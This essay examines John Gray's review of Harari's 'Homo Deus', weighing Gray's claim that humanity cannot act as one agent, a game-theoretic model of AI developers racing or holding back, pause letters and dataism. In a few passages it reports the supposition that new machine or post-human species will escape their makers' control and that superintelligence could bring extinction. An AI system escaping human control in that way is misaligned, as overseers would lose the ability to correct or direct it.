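# John Gray's review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Homo Deus"

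## What Harari forecast and how Gray came to answer it

*Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow*, by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, is about what people may do with biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) in the twenty-first century. Harari argued that humankind had largely brought famine, plague and war under control and would next try to give itself the powers of a god. The British philosopher John Gray reviewed the book in the New Statesman, a London political weekly. He replied that there is no agent called "humanity" that could attempt this, and that whatever beings come after us will be as divided and directionless as we are.

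### From famine to godhood

Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) is a revised version of a text he had published in Hebrew the year before as *The History of Tomorrow*. He begins the first chapter, *The New Human Agenda*, by picturing humanity as one person who wakes up at the dawn of the third millennium and opens a diary to see what is on the agenda. For thousands of years the agenda had been famine, plague and war. Smith (2016), in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, reported that Harari started from the same three when someone in London asked him for the book's central thesis.

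Harari claims that people have turned famine, plague and war from uncontrollable forces of nature into manageable problems. All three still happen, but he blames famines on politicians, not the weather. When an epidemic gets out of hand, governments now set up a commission of inquiry, whereas they once organised mass prayers. Smallpox infected 15 million people in 1967 and nobody in 2014. Of the roughly 56 million people who died in 2012, he counts 120,000 killed in war and 500,000 by crime, against 800,000 suicides and 1.5 million deaths from diabetes. He explains the decline of war partly by nuclear weapons, which made fighting between superpowers suicidal, and partly by an economy in which wealth comes from knowledge, which an army cannot seize the way it can a mine or a wheat field. He adds that nothing guarantees this peace, and that cyber warfare might upset it.

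Harari reasons that people are rarely satisfied with success, so new goals will replace the old agenda. One candidate is protecting the planet from the side effects of economic growth, but he thinks people have done very little about it so far. He expects them to pursue immortality, happiness and divinity with more energy.

Immortality comes first because modern medicine treats death as a collection of technical faults, such as a blocked artery or a spreading tumour, and doctors who have fixed one fault have no reason not to try to fix the next. Google had already launched Calico, a company whose stated mission was to solve death. Harari thinks hopes of eternal youth in this century are premature. Average life expectancy rose from forty to seventy because fewer people died young, and by his account medicine has not lengthened the natural human lifespan by a single year. He still expects people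 to try, because they fear death and because scientists and investors will gladly pay for the attempt.

The second project is happiness, which prosperity alone does not seem to deliver. American output grew from $2 trillion to $12 trillion between 1950 and 2000, yet studies found Americans about as satisfied with life in the 1990s as in the 1950s. Harari says this is because expectations rise along with living conditions and because body chemistry governs how content anyone can feel. In a passage Gray quotes, Harari concludes that raising happiness worldwide would mean manipulating human biochemistry.

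Harari uses "divinity" to mean godlike powers of creation and destruction, which he expects people to seek through three kinds of engineering. Biological engineers would rewrite the existing human body's genetic code and rewire its brain. Cyborg engineers would combine the body with devices such as bionic hands, artificial eyes and tiny robots that patrol the bloodstream. The most radical engineers would use no organic parts and would replace the brain's networks with intelligent software. Harari writes that once mind no longer depends on biology, human history will end and "a completely new process will begin". Gray calls the beings that might result "post-human", a word he uses for both altered people and machines.

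### Who decides

Alongside these projects, Harari describes a change in whom people trust to make decisions. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, also titled *Homo Deus*, Harari (2017) said that medieval Europeans looked to God for authority, through scripture or a priest. Over the last two or three centuries, people came to look inside themselves instead, so that voters decide who should rule and customers decide whether a car is any good. Now, he argued, authority is moving to algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and Harari applies the word to living things as well as to computers.

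Harari's example was choosing a book. A medieval reader asked the priest, who recommended the Bible. A modern reader wandered round a bookshop and followed a gut feeling. An Amazon customer gets a recommendation computed from the habits of millions of other customers, and the company can also see which pages a Kindle owner reads slowly and where that person gives up. With sensors for heart rate and brain activity, Amazon would know the emotional effect of every sentence. Harari argued that for people to hand over their decisions, the algorithm only has to do better than the average person, and people make terrible mistakes about what to study and whom to marry. Drivers who have ignored Google Maps and ended up in a traffic jam have already learned to trust it.

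Harari warned the same audience that rich people could buy biological advantages and become a superior caste, while automation could leave behind a "useless class" whose labour neither armies nor employers wanted.

### Two meanings of humanism

Harari and Gray mean different things by humanism. Harari uses the word for the modern creed that human feelings and choices, not gods, are the highest source of meaning and authority. A democrat who trusts the voter and an economist who trusts the customer are both humanists in this sense. Gray uses it for the belief, which he traces to Christianity, that humankind stands apart from other animals and can shape its own future.

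Someone who let an algorithm make every personal decision, hoping the species would then take charge of its destiny, would have abandoned humanism as Harari defines it but kept it as Gray defines it. Gray accuses Harari of roughly this. Harari thinks he is describing the decline of humanism, but in Gray's view he is still preaching it.

Harari names two creeds that might follow. Techno-humanists accept that *Homo sapiens* has run its course and want to use technology to build "a much superior human model", in the words of the reader's notes in Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*. They keep human experience at the centre. Dataists hold that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value is its contribution to processing data. On that view, people matter only as data processors, and once better processors exist there is no particular reason to keep people, even improved ones.

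### Prediction or possibility

It is hard to tell how firmly Harari means all this. At the Carnegie Council he said that the scenarios in his talk were "not forecasts" but possibilities, and that anyone who disliked them could still do something about them. As proof that people can use the same technology very differently, he pointed to a night photograph of Korea from space, with the South lit up and the North dark. A few minutes later, answering a question, he said that AI would fundamentally change the job market and called this "a prediction I'm willing to stand behind".

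The book also mixes prediction with qualification. In *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*, an extract published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Harari writes that the pursuit of immortality, bliss and divinity is "what humankind as a collective will do". He adds that most individuals will play a minor part or none, since elites will reach for eternal youth while billions of others still face poverty and violence. He is predicting this pursuit, not recommending it, and says it may turn out to be a big mistake. He doesn't promise that it will succeed either, and notes that the communist attempt to overcome inequality shaped Russian history in the twentieth century but failed. The qualification he calls most important is that the prediction is a way of discussing present choices, so if people choose differently and prove him wrong, "all the better". He cites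 Karl Marx, whose forecast of revolution in the leading industrial countries failed partly because capitalists read his work and improved the lot of their workers.

The one fairly definite claim in these passages is that powerful people are likely to try for these things. Harari hedges on whether they will succeed and whether they should, and he partly hedges on whether they will try, since he hopes readers will change course. It would be unfair to treat *Homo Deus* as a prophecy that humans will become gods. But Harari does write "will do", and a critic may hold him to it. Gray does, and the only qualification he quotes is that most people will not be doing this. The other qualifications are also in the book, so Harari did not invent them later to answer critics.

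### Gray and his review

Gray had spent years attacking the kind of belief he found in *Homo Deus*. He is a political philosopher from a working-class family in the north-east of England, and he was Professor of European Thought at the London School of Economics until he retired in 2008. When he reviewed Harari, he was the New Statesman's lead book reviewer. A critic in the Sydney Review of Books describes him as offering "the disconsolations of philosophy". His best-known book, *Straw Dogs* (2002), attacks humanism, in his own sense of the word. It argues that secular people who believe in humanity's special place have kept a Christian doctrine while dropping the God who made sense of it, and that humans will go on using technology to damage the planet and one another. The literary critic Terry Eagleton objected that the starry-eyed rationalist Gray attacks had died out with John Stuart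 Mill in the nineteenth century. Eagleton's objection raises the question of whether Harari holds the belief Gray criticises or Gray has wrongly attributed it to him.

Gray admired *Sapiens*, Harari's earlier history of the species, as a powerful challenge to the faith that humankind can shape its future. He thought *Homo Deus* showed signs of haste, and that Harari had let back in the idea *Sapiens* had done so much to weaken.

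The review probably dates from 2016, the year people usually give, although the magazine's website assigns it to the issue of 15 February 2017. Underdown's *Homo Deus*, a review for Times Higher Education, dates the British edition to 8 September 2016, which would make a February review five months late. The American edition did come out that February, which may explain the website's label. Gray also discusses anti-liberal forces gathering in Europe and the United States without mentioning Donald Trump's election victory, which would be a strange omission in February 2017. If he was writing in the autumn of 2016, he doubted the triumph of liberalism before that election.

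Gray argues that only particular human beings exist, with their old enmities, so "humanity" can neither make itself divine nor slow technology down; if one group slowed it, a rival would speed it up again. He thinks Harari is wrong that liberalism has defeated its competitors, but right that secular liberals took ideas such as the soul and free will from religion. Dataism will not replace the old faiths, in Gray's view, because it gives people no place in the story. Techno-humanists disagree about what a better human would be, so there will probably be as many kinds of post-human as there are groups able to make them. Gray agrees with Harari that nobody planned the development of human beings, but says Harari fails to see that nobody will plan what comes next either. New species will escape their makers' control and develop without direction. Some may be conscious, and then they may be as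 inwardly divided as we are. Gray suggests that Harari misses this because he cannot give up an idea left over from monotheism, that humankind is a single subject pursuing common ends. If godlike beings do appear, Gray says, they will resemble Homer's warring gods.

Gray adds a less flattering explanation, that "perhaps" a book of this kind has to offer some hope to sell. The evidence for this is thin. O'Connell (2016) reviewed the same book that September in *Superhuman after all*, called it "impressive but bleak", and said it had left him feeling bleak about the future.

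Gray's quotations are close to the book but not exact. He opens with a sentence that calls the pursuit of divine powers the "next big project of humankind". In *The New Human Agenda*, Harari calls the search for happiness "the second big project", after immortality and before divinity. On its own, Gray's opening makes godhood look like the only successor to the old agenda, though he later quotes Harari naming all three aims. Gray also quotes Harari as saying that this is not what "most people" will do but what "humanity as a collective" will do, where the published extract has "most individuals" and "humankind". He may have worked from an advance proof. The change from "humankind" to "humanity" hardly matters, because Harari uses both words for the same thing, and he did write "as a collective", the phrase on which Gray's first objection rests. But Gray omits the next sentence, in which Harari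 says that most people will probably play only a minor role, if any.

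## Gray's argument that humanity cannot act as one

Gray asks who is supposed to carry out the project Harari describes. He makes the argument in a few sentences of his New Statesman review and doesn't set out the steps. Written out, they are roughly these:

1. A project needs an agent, someone or something that can set itself an aim and pursue it.
2. A group is an agent only if its members share enough aims and have some way of deciding what to do.
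3. Humankind has neither. All that exists, Gray writes, is "the multifarious human animal, with its historic enmities and intractable divisions".
4. So "humanity" cannot upgrade itself into a god, and it cannot put the brakes on technology either.

Gray never states the second step, but he needs it, because people's divisions only matter here if acting together takes some unity.

Near the end of his first chapter, Harari imagines frightened readers hoping that somebody will slow things down, and replies that "nobody knows where the brakes are". Gray says this misses the point, because humankind could not press the brakes even if someone found them. If one group did slow down, its rivals would soon speed things up again.

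Gray argues that humankind is not an agent, and he also predicts what rival groups will do. The prediction matters more to anyone who wants to restrain AI, and it does not follow from the first claim.

### What a group needs before it can act

Gray accepts that some groups can act, since he expects "governments and powerful corporations" to create the first post-human species. He therefore needs a way to explain why a corporation can act but humanity cannot. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer one in their work on group agents. List explains in *Group agency and social ontology* that social scientists often have good reason to attribute intentions to groups as well as to individuals, although a group's agency still depends on the people in it.

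List and Pettit define an agent as something that has a picture of how things are, aims, and the capacity to process both and act on them. A company qualifies because it has accounts, targets and a board, but a mere collection of people, such as everyone with red hair, does not. Pettit (2023) also counts churches, trade unions and states as group agents. He lists five requirements: flexibility in pursuing a purpose, members who go along with it, authority for a voice that speaks for them, a way of constructing that voice, and the capacity to make commitments.

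Constructing a single voice for humankind is hard, and List and Pettit are known for showing why. Suppose three equal blocs of humankind vote on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The first bloc thinks it is dangerous and that anything so dangerous should be banned, so it wants a ban. The second agrees about the danger but thinks a ban would be worse. The third would ban anything that dangerous but doesn't think superintelligence is. Two of the three blocs therefore believe superintelligence is dangerous, two believe it should be banned if it is dangerous, and two vote against banning it. These majority positions contradict one another even though each bloc is consistent. A company can escape this problem because its board can settle which vote counts, but humankind has no board. The United Nations is the nearest thing, but it represents governments,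 and any of five of them can veto a Security Council resolution.

So Gray's third step holds, though not quite for the reason he gives. Many states contain old enmities and still collect taxes and sign treaties. Humankind cannot act as one because it lacks the institutions to do so. It might one day build them, so the third step is true now but may not remain true.

Harari ought to accept this much. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he compares states, churches, armies and corporations to bodies, whose cells work towards common goals because nerves and hormones carry information between them. He says the big question about any such organisation is how its members cooperate. By that standard, he should be able to explain what makes humankind cooperate to pursue immortality, but he doesn't do so in the passage Gray quotes.

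### Harari's best reply

Harari could answer that "humankind" is shorthand for a trend. Humankind moved into cities during the twentieth century, and nobody had to decide that it should. Likewise, if enough laboratories, investors and governments pursue longer life and greater powers, saying that humankind is pursuing them doesn't require believing in a collective agent.

There is good evidence that Harari meant something like this. At the Carnegie Council in 2017, he said people would use technology to upgrade "ourselves—or at least some of us". He also warned there about a superior caste, which would be odd if he thought the species acted as one. Gray quotes a sentence in which Harari says the quest is being taken up by "individuals, organisations, corporations and governments", all of which are agents by Pettit's standard or Gray's.

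But the shorthand doesn't cover everything Harari wrote. LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis* reproduces the sentence that Gray misquotes in his opening, in which humankind's "third big project" is to acquire divine powers "for us". Harari adds that all three projects may be one, so Gray's "next" is less misleading than it first seems. The phrase "for us" implies a group that benefits, which a trend doesn't have, and most of that group won't get the powers if only a rich caste does.

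The same difficulty affects Harari's advice, in the published extract, that "we" had better make up our minds about the new technologies before they make up our minds for us. A process like the growth of cities cannot make decisions, so Gray is entitled to ask who "we" are. Harari's story about Marx suggests an answer. The capitalists who read Marx and improved their workers' lot acted country by country, mostly to protect themselves, rather than as a single agent. On Harari's telling, that was enough to prevent the revolution Marx had predicted. The advice makes sense if "we" means readers, voters and governments who might each behave differently after a warning.

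Gray is therefore right to object to Harari's wording, which is sometimes misleading. But replacing "humankind" with "powerful groups" would answer his objection to most of the forecast.

### A relic of monotheism?

Gray blames Harari's way of writing on monotheism, which he thinks left behind the idea of humankind as "some kind of universal subject". He says polytheistic faiths lack this idea because they see people as having essentially different goals and values.

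The Stoics are hard to reconcile with Gray's argument. Zeno of Citium founded their school around 300 BC in Athens, where people worshipped many gods. Plutarch reports that Zeno wanted all human beings to regard one another as fellow citizens under a common law. More than four centuries later, the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who also presided over Rome's public sacrifices, argued that the world is a kind of city because all humans share reason.

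Gray could reply that Stoicism was a philosophy, not a faith, and that the Stoics believed in a single divine reason, which brought them closer to monotheism than their neighbours were. He could also say that shared citizenship is different from a shared project. Many Stoics thought that fire periodically consumed the world and that everything then happened again, which leaves humankind little to strive for. These are fair replies. The Stoics show that people in a polytheistic culture could think of humankind as one community, but not that anyone there thought of it as one agent acting through history.

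Where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the heavens partly because he thought God had put it there, and he was right that the planets move in ellipses. But if Harari finds it obvious that humankind pursues common ends only because he grew up in a culture shaped by monotheism, then the fact that it seems obvious to him is no evidence that it is true, and there is reason to ask for an argument. Gray's passage on monotheism may explain why Harari made a mistake, but the case that the idea is mistaken has to rest on the argument Gray gave before he turned to religion.

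### Brakes without a driver

Harari gives three reasons for thinking nobody can slow or stop technological development, and Gray quotes only one. The first is that no expert understands the whole picture, the second is that economic growth depends on constant technological advance, and the third is that treatments turn into enhancements. Surgeons used plastic surgery on war injuries before it became a beauty industry, and embryo selection may begin with severe disease and end with designer babies. None of these reasons requires humankind to be an agent. The last two describe people pursuing their own ends and producing a result nobody chose, which is how Gray himself thinks history works. Harari also grants that people can resist a technology, and cites the rejection of eugenics.

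A group can slow down without anyone in charge, as drivers do on a foggy motorway. Restraint is harder for rivals, because each may gain by speeding up when the others slow down. In a small example of what restraint would take, two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to race towards a dangerous system or hold back. The payoffs are invented for illustration, with A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
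| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A and B choose only once, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is a fair picture of what Gray expects.

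Now suppose they face the same choice repeatedly, and each values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Suppose also that each holds back until the other races, then races forever. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Racing now brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more, so developers who care even moderately about the future can keep holding back. Repetition doesn't guarantee this, and they can also end up racing forever.

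Verification can achieve the same result in a single round. If inspectors catch half of all secret racers, and those caught lose 3, the average penalty for racing is 1.5. Racing then yields an average of 2.5 against a rival who holds back and −0.5 against one who races. Holding back yields 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases.

Developers' choices also depend on their beliefs. If they came to think that winning would endanger the winner too, and valued it at 2 instead of 4, each would want to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do so. Harari's warnings could help persuade them of that danger.

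Gray has a good answer in the case of AI. A developer who expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent lead may also expect that no one could punish it later. Inspectors would have to find a secret project in time, and every additional competitor makes that harder. These obstacles are serious, but they concern detection, penalties and the size of the prize, and A and B can overcome them without becoming one agent.

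Governments did act together in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Because any one country might have preferred to let the others bear the cost, the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries switch. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was making one of the banned CFCs again, as Gray would predict, but they traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. CFCs were an easier case than AI because manufacturers could sell substitutes, whereas nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would give its owner the same advantage.

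### Gray and Harari on pausing AI

Gray has applied his argument to AI at least twice since the review. *The human era is ending* (Gray, August 2023) discusses a new edition of *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book warning that superintelligent machines could destroy us. It begins with the mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine. By 1998 Good thought "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

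Gray agrees about the competition. He writes that there is "no chance of any pause", since companies and armies will push on as fast as they can, and that no "species-wide agent" could guide the technology. But he allows that some societies might opt out, and that others might manage to use AI mainly for purposes they think good. That is a large concession, because it means some people can hold back even if no one can make everybody do so.

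His other example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. He says no global authority that could curb it is in sight. The United States government limited it on its own for a time, by pausing funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017.

In April 2026 Gray reviewed *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the review, *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, Gray calls global bans unenforceable. If the United States or the European Union forbids some research, he expects China and a growing number of other countries to continue it, and he writes that there is no "we" that could halt the process. He praises Hassabis for refusing to sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause, and finds "more dignity in being a player" than in trying to leave the game. Developers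 who take that advice will end up in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Hassabis is less resigned than Gray. He has proposed an international body to coordinate the last steps to human-level AI, though he accepts that one or two holdouts could be disastrous.

Gray ends by asking whether "we" can learn to coexist with AI. But if no "we" can halt AI, it is not obvious which "we" could learn to live with it. Presumably he means many people and governments, each adapting in its own way. That is a good use of the word, but Harari can use "we" in the same sense.

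Harari did sign the letter Hassabis refused to sign, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories would not act quickly. They gave human cloning, inherited changes to human genes and, contrary to Gray, gain-of-function research as examples of technologies that society had already paused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* describes the call as addressed to "a very small pool of actors". Gray's point about rivalry applies to a request to a handful of companies, though his point about the species does not. He was also right about the result, since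 the letter had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

Harari signed two more appeals in 2025. One was for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* lists him as a co-signatory, and Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that the signatories wanted agreement by the end of 2026. Harari writes on the Red Lines website that "humans must agree" on such limits, which is the kind of sentence Gray objects to. The other, from the Future of Life Institute, was for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

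At an event in London in October 2026, the journalist Maria Ressa asked Harari whether AI development should be stopped or paused. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he answered that this is "obviously not what we advocate" and pointed to AI's potential benefits for medicine and transport, but added "don't race to superintelligence". His answer is consistent with the position of the 2023 signatories, who also said they did not want a pause on AI development in general, but "don't race" is milder than the prohibition he signed in 2025.

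Harari argues that humans can keep control of AI if states act now, according to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his interview with The Economist. He says the people who call the loss of control inevitable are often the heads of AI companies, whom the claim relieves of responsibility. Gray's conclusion that humanity cannot act as one would suit them too.

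### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 mostly support Gray on rivalry. In February Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics faulted the company for this in a public statement, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). A developer with a unilateral commitment holds back regardless of what the others do, which risks a payoff of 0 in the table.

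OpenAI did slow down briefly. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So a company can hold back a model it distrusts, but OpenAI continued to compete.

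Some people inside the industry want governments to change the incentives. Tachles' *Warnungen von Sanders und Harari* reported in August that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the Trump administration to support international efforts to rein in AI development. The US and China have since set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping again in November, said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These steps fall far short of the red lines Harari and his co-signatories wanted by the end of the year. They still go further than Gray's picture of China simply pressing on would suggest, although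 a channel for incidents would not show either government whether the other was racing in secret.

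## Dataism, free will and conscious machines

Harari's account of dataism rests on the biological claim that organisms are algorithms, and does not need humankind to act as one. He uses the same claim to argue that nobody has free will and that machines may overtake people without becoming conscious. In his review, Gray doesn't dispute the biology but accuses Harari of failing to follow it through.

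### Organisms as algorithms

A vending machine's gears and circuits follow a fixed procedure to deliver a drink when someone inserts coins and presses a button. Harari thinks people work in much the same way, except that their procedures run through sensations, emotions and thoughts. One of his examples in *Homo Deus* is a baboon that sees bananas on a tree and a lion nearby. Whether the bananas are worth the risk depends on how hungry the baboon is, how far away the lion is and whether the lion is awake. Harari says the fear or boldness the baboon feels is the result of a calculation, even though it does no sums. Natural selection shaped the procedure, because baboons that calculated badly left fewer offspring.

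Harari, as quoted in a review for Inference, describes a human being as many algorithms "lacking a single inner voice or a single self". If so, voters and customers have no true self to consult, and humanism in Harari's sense loses its foundation. An outside algorithm with enough data might also predict what people want better than they can themselves. Harari sees no reason to think that flesh can calculate anything silicon can't, because a sum comes out the same on a wooden abacus as on a plastic one.

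Dataism includes a theory of value. The word is older than Harari's book. In February 2013 the New York Times columnist David Brooks used "data-ism" as a name for "the rising philosophy of the day", which assumes that people should measure whatever they can and that data will let them see past emotion and ideology. Brooks said he was sceptical, but he praised data for exposing false intuitions, such as the belief that basketball players have hot streaks. In 2018, however, the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a statistical bias in the original research, and when they corrected it, the data showed hot streaks.

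Harari's dataists believe something much grander. In *Homo Deus* they see the whole species as one data-processing system, with individual people as its chips, and history as the gradual improvement of that system by four methods:

1. Adding processors. A city has more computing power than a village.
2. Varying the processors. A peasant, a priest and a physician may come up with ideas that three hunter-gatherers would not.
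3. Connecting them. Ten cities that trade with one another will probably invent more than ten isolated ones.
4. Letting data move freely along the connections. Roads are of little use if bandits or a suspicious ruler keep merchants off them.

The dataists expect this history to end in an even better processor, an "Internet of All Things", after which *Homo sapiens* will have done its job and can disappear. Harari has them argue that this shouldn't trouble anyone, because humans are superior to chickens only because they take in more data and process it with better algorithms. A system that did both better than humans would, by the same reasoning, be superior to humans.

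The word "only" turns a description into a value judgement. Someone could agree that people process more data than chickens and deny that this is why people matter. If a creature matters because it can suffer or enjoy its life, a chicken has some moral claim on us, while a processor without feelings has none, however fast it is. A reviewer for Public Discourse (2018) identified two propositions that dataists add to the biology, neither of which a biologist could discover in an organism: that more complex information structures are better than simpler ones, and that information wants to be free.

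Harari reports this theory of value without adopting it. In Noema's interview *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, he says he is not calling dataism good. *Homo Deus* also discusses the suffering of farm animals at length, a concern that fits poorly with ranking creatures by processing power. He treats the biology differently, presenting it for most of the book as what life scientists now believe, then asking near the end whether organisms are really just algorithms. The Public Discourse reviewer fairly wondered how that could be a question when Harari had given no serious reason to doubt that they are.

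### A creed without a congregation

Gray doubts that dataism will ever rival the traditional religions. In his New Statesman review he says its main supporters are Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors, who are powerful but few. Meanwhile the old faiths are spreading, and he cites Christianity in China and Islam in Africa.

China was a poor choice. About 2% of Chinese adults identified as Christian in both 2010 and 2018, according to a large national survey cited in *Christianity*, a chapter of Pew Research Center's 2023 report on religion in China. Christianity had grown fast before that. Official statistics suggest that the number of Protestants in registered churches rose from 3 million in 1982 to 10 million in 1997, and journalists and scholars were still describing a boom when Gray wrote. The surveys may well miss people. About 7% of adults say they believe in Jesus Christ or in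 God under the name Chinese Catholics use, though more than half of them also believe in figures such as Buddha or Taoist immortals. Pew also can't rule out that Christianity kept growing while believers became more afraid to admit their faith. But Lee (2025) reports in *Growth of Christianity in China May Have Come to an End* that two Pew researchers looked at 19 national surveys since the early 2000s and found no clear evidence that the Christian share was still rising.

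Gray's claim about Islam in Africa is slightly better supported. Pew Research Center's *Religion in sub-Saharan Africa* puts the number of Muslims there at 369 million in 2020, up 34% in ten years. The region's whole population grew by 31%, so the Muslim share rose by about one percentage point, to 33%. Muslims increased by more than 90 million, but only roughly 8 million of that came from their growing faster than the population as a whole. The number of Christians also grew by 31%. Most of this growth comes from a young population having children, so it is weak evidence for Gray's explanation that the old religions spread because they give meaning to people's lives.

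Gray appears to be right that dataism has no mass following, although his examples are weak. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) names Wiccans and Zoroastrians among the world's smaller religious groups, but no dataists. It reports that the share of people worldwide with any religion fell slightly over the decade, from 76.7% to 75.8%, but people without a religion aren't necessarily dataists. Their share grew even though they are older on average and have fewer children, mainly because many people brought up as Christians stopped identifying as Christian.

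He goes further and says dataism *cannot* do what the old religions do, because it leaves people on the margins or consigns them to extinction. This is less certain. In *The Rise of Data Religion*, the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, Harari (2016) wrote that dataists promise happiness, peace, prosperity and even eternal life. They also give humanity a "cosmic vocation", which is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and then merge into it. This gives people a role, though a temporary one. Some Hindus have long hoped for liberation through union with an ultimate reality, so people can find meaning in a future that has no separate place for them.

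Gray also quotes Harari's remark that dataism could gain "enormous popularity and power", as Christianity did. In the book, Harari makes the remark while discussing what would happen if dataism were false. He argues that earlier creeds conquered much of the world despite their factual mistakes, so being wrong about organisms might not stop dataism.

### Authority without believers

Harari also uses "dataism" for the shift of authority from human feelings to algorithms, and Gray's objection hardly applies to this meaning. In the Noema interview Harari imagines a company that rejects a job applicant on an algorithm's recommendation. Nobody there can explain why, since they wouldn't need the algorithm if they could judge as well themselves. The managers only have to trust the result. They need no opinion about whether the universe consists of data, and the applicant may think the algorithm is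 worthless. Harari expects medicine to persuade everyone else, because most people will let a company or a government monitor their bodies if it can catch a cancer early. He adds that there is a good chance the wisdom of algorithms will be "just a myth", and that people will defer to them anyway.

In the Cambridge abstract, Harari said dataists expected elections to become "as obsolete as rain dances and flint knives". Nothing like that has happened, but voters have begun to consult AI. AP-NORC found in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) that 21% of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. Looking up a candidate is closer to reading a newspaper than to letting an algorithm choose one, so this is at most an early stage of what Harari described. As the poll's title suggests, people can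 use AI without much enthusiasm for it. Their use of AI also doesn't prove that it is reliable. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that, in a test of seven chatbots, 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date.

In his later book *Nexus* (2024), Harari attacks the "naive view of information", a belief close to dataism. People who hold it think that enough information leads to truth, and truth to both power and wisdom. They expect a network that deceives itself to lose eventually to more honest rivals, and they blame most errors, and even most disagreements about values, on a lack of information. On this view, a racist simply hasn't learned enough biology and history. Harari finds the same optimism in an 1858 editorial about the telegraph, in Ronald Reagan's claim that the microchip would bring down totalitarian rule,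 and in Google's mission statement.

Harari agrees that information often helps. Only three of the twelve children in the poet Goethe's family over two generations, counting Goethe, reached adulthood, and he says doctors could not have improved such odds without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data. But he argues that large networks usually hold their members together with fictions, and that Nazism and Stalinism were among the strongest networks people have ever built. Connecting more processors and letting data flow between them can therefore make a society more powerful without making it wiser.

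This weakens the practical case for obeying a network because it is big, but it doesn't refute the dataists' theory of value, since someone who values the flow of data for its own sake needn't care whether the data are true. In *Nexus*, Harari changes his emphasis more than he retracts his earlier view. He had already said in the interview that the authority of algorithms might rest on a myth, and in the epilogue of *Nexus* he describes *Homo Deus* as a warning.

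### Manipulators without free will

Harari argues that neurons fire either because of earlier events or at random, as radioactive atoms decay, and that neither leaves room for free will. If organisms lack free will, he continues, "we could manipulate and even control their desires" with drugs, genetic engineering or direct brain stimulation. *Homo Deus* gives the example of rats that Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues in New York fitted with electrodes in 2002. The researchers steered a rat round obstacles by remote control, stimulating one part of its brain to signal a turn and another to reward it for obeying. Harari thinks the rat turned left because it wanted to, although someone at a keyboard had given it that desire.

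Even if people have no free will, it does not follow that they can be controlled. Clouds have no free will, and nobody can steer them. People can also influence one another's desires whether or not anyone is free, as advertisers do. A manipulator needs to know which causes produce which desires, and needs a way to apply those causes. The rats are better evidence for Harari's conclusion than his argument about neurons is.

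Gray asks in the New Statesman who "we" are, and suggests that Harari may mean an elite of benevolent scientists. But if choice is an illusion, Gray says, the manipulators will be no freer than the people they manipulate.

Gray's argument works against anyone who imagines that scientists stand outside nature and freely choose what everyone else should want. By Harari's own reasoning, Talwar's neurons fired by cause or by chance, just as the rat's did, yet Talwar steered the rat and not the other way round. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without having any freedom. For one person to control another, the first person's aims have to reliably shape the second person's behaviour, and Gray's argument gives no reason to think that impossible. So even if officials lack free will too, that is no reason to worry less about a government with access to its citizens' brains.

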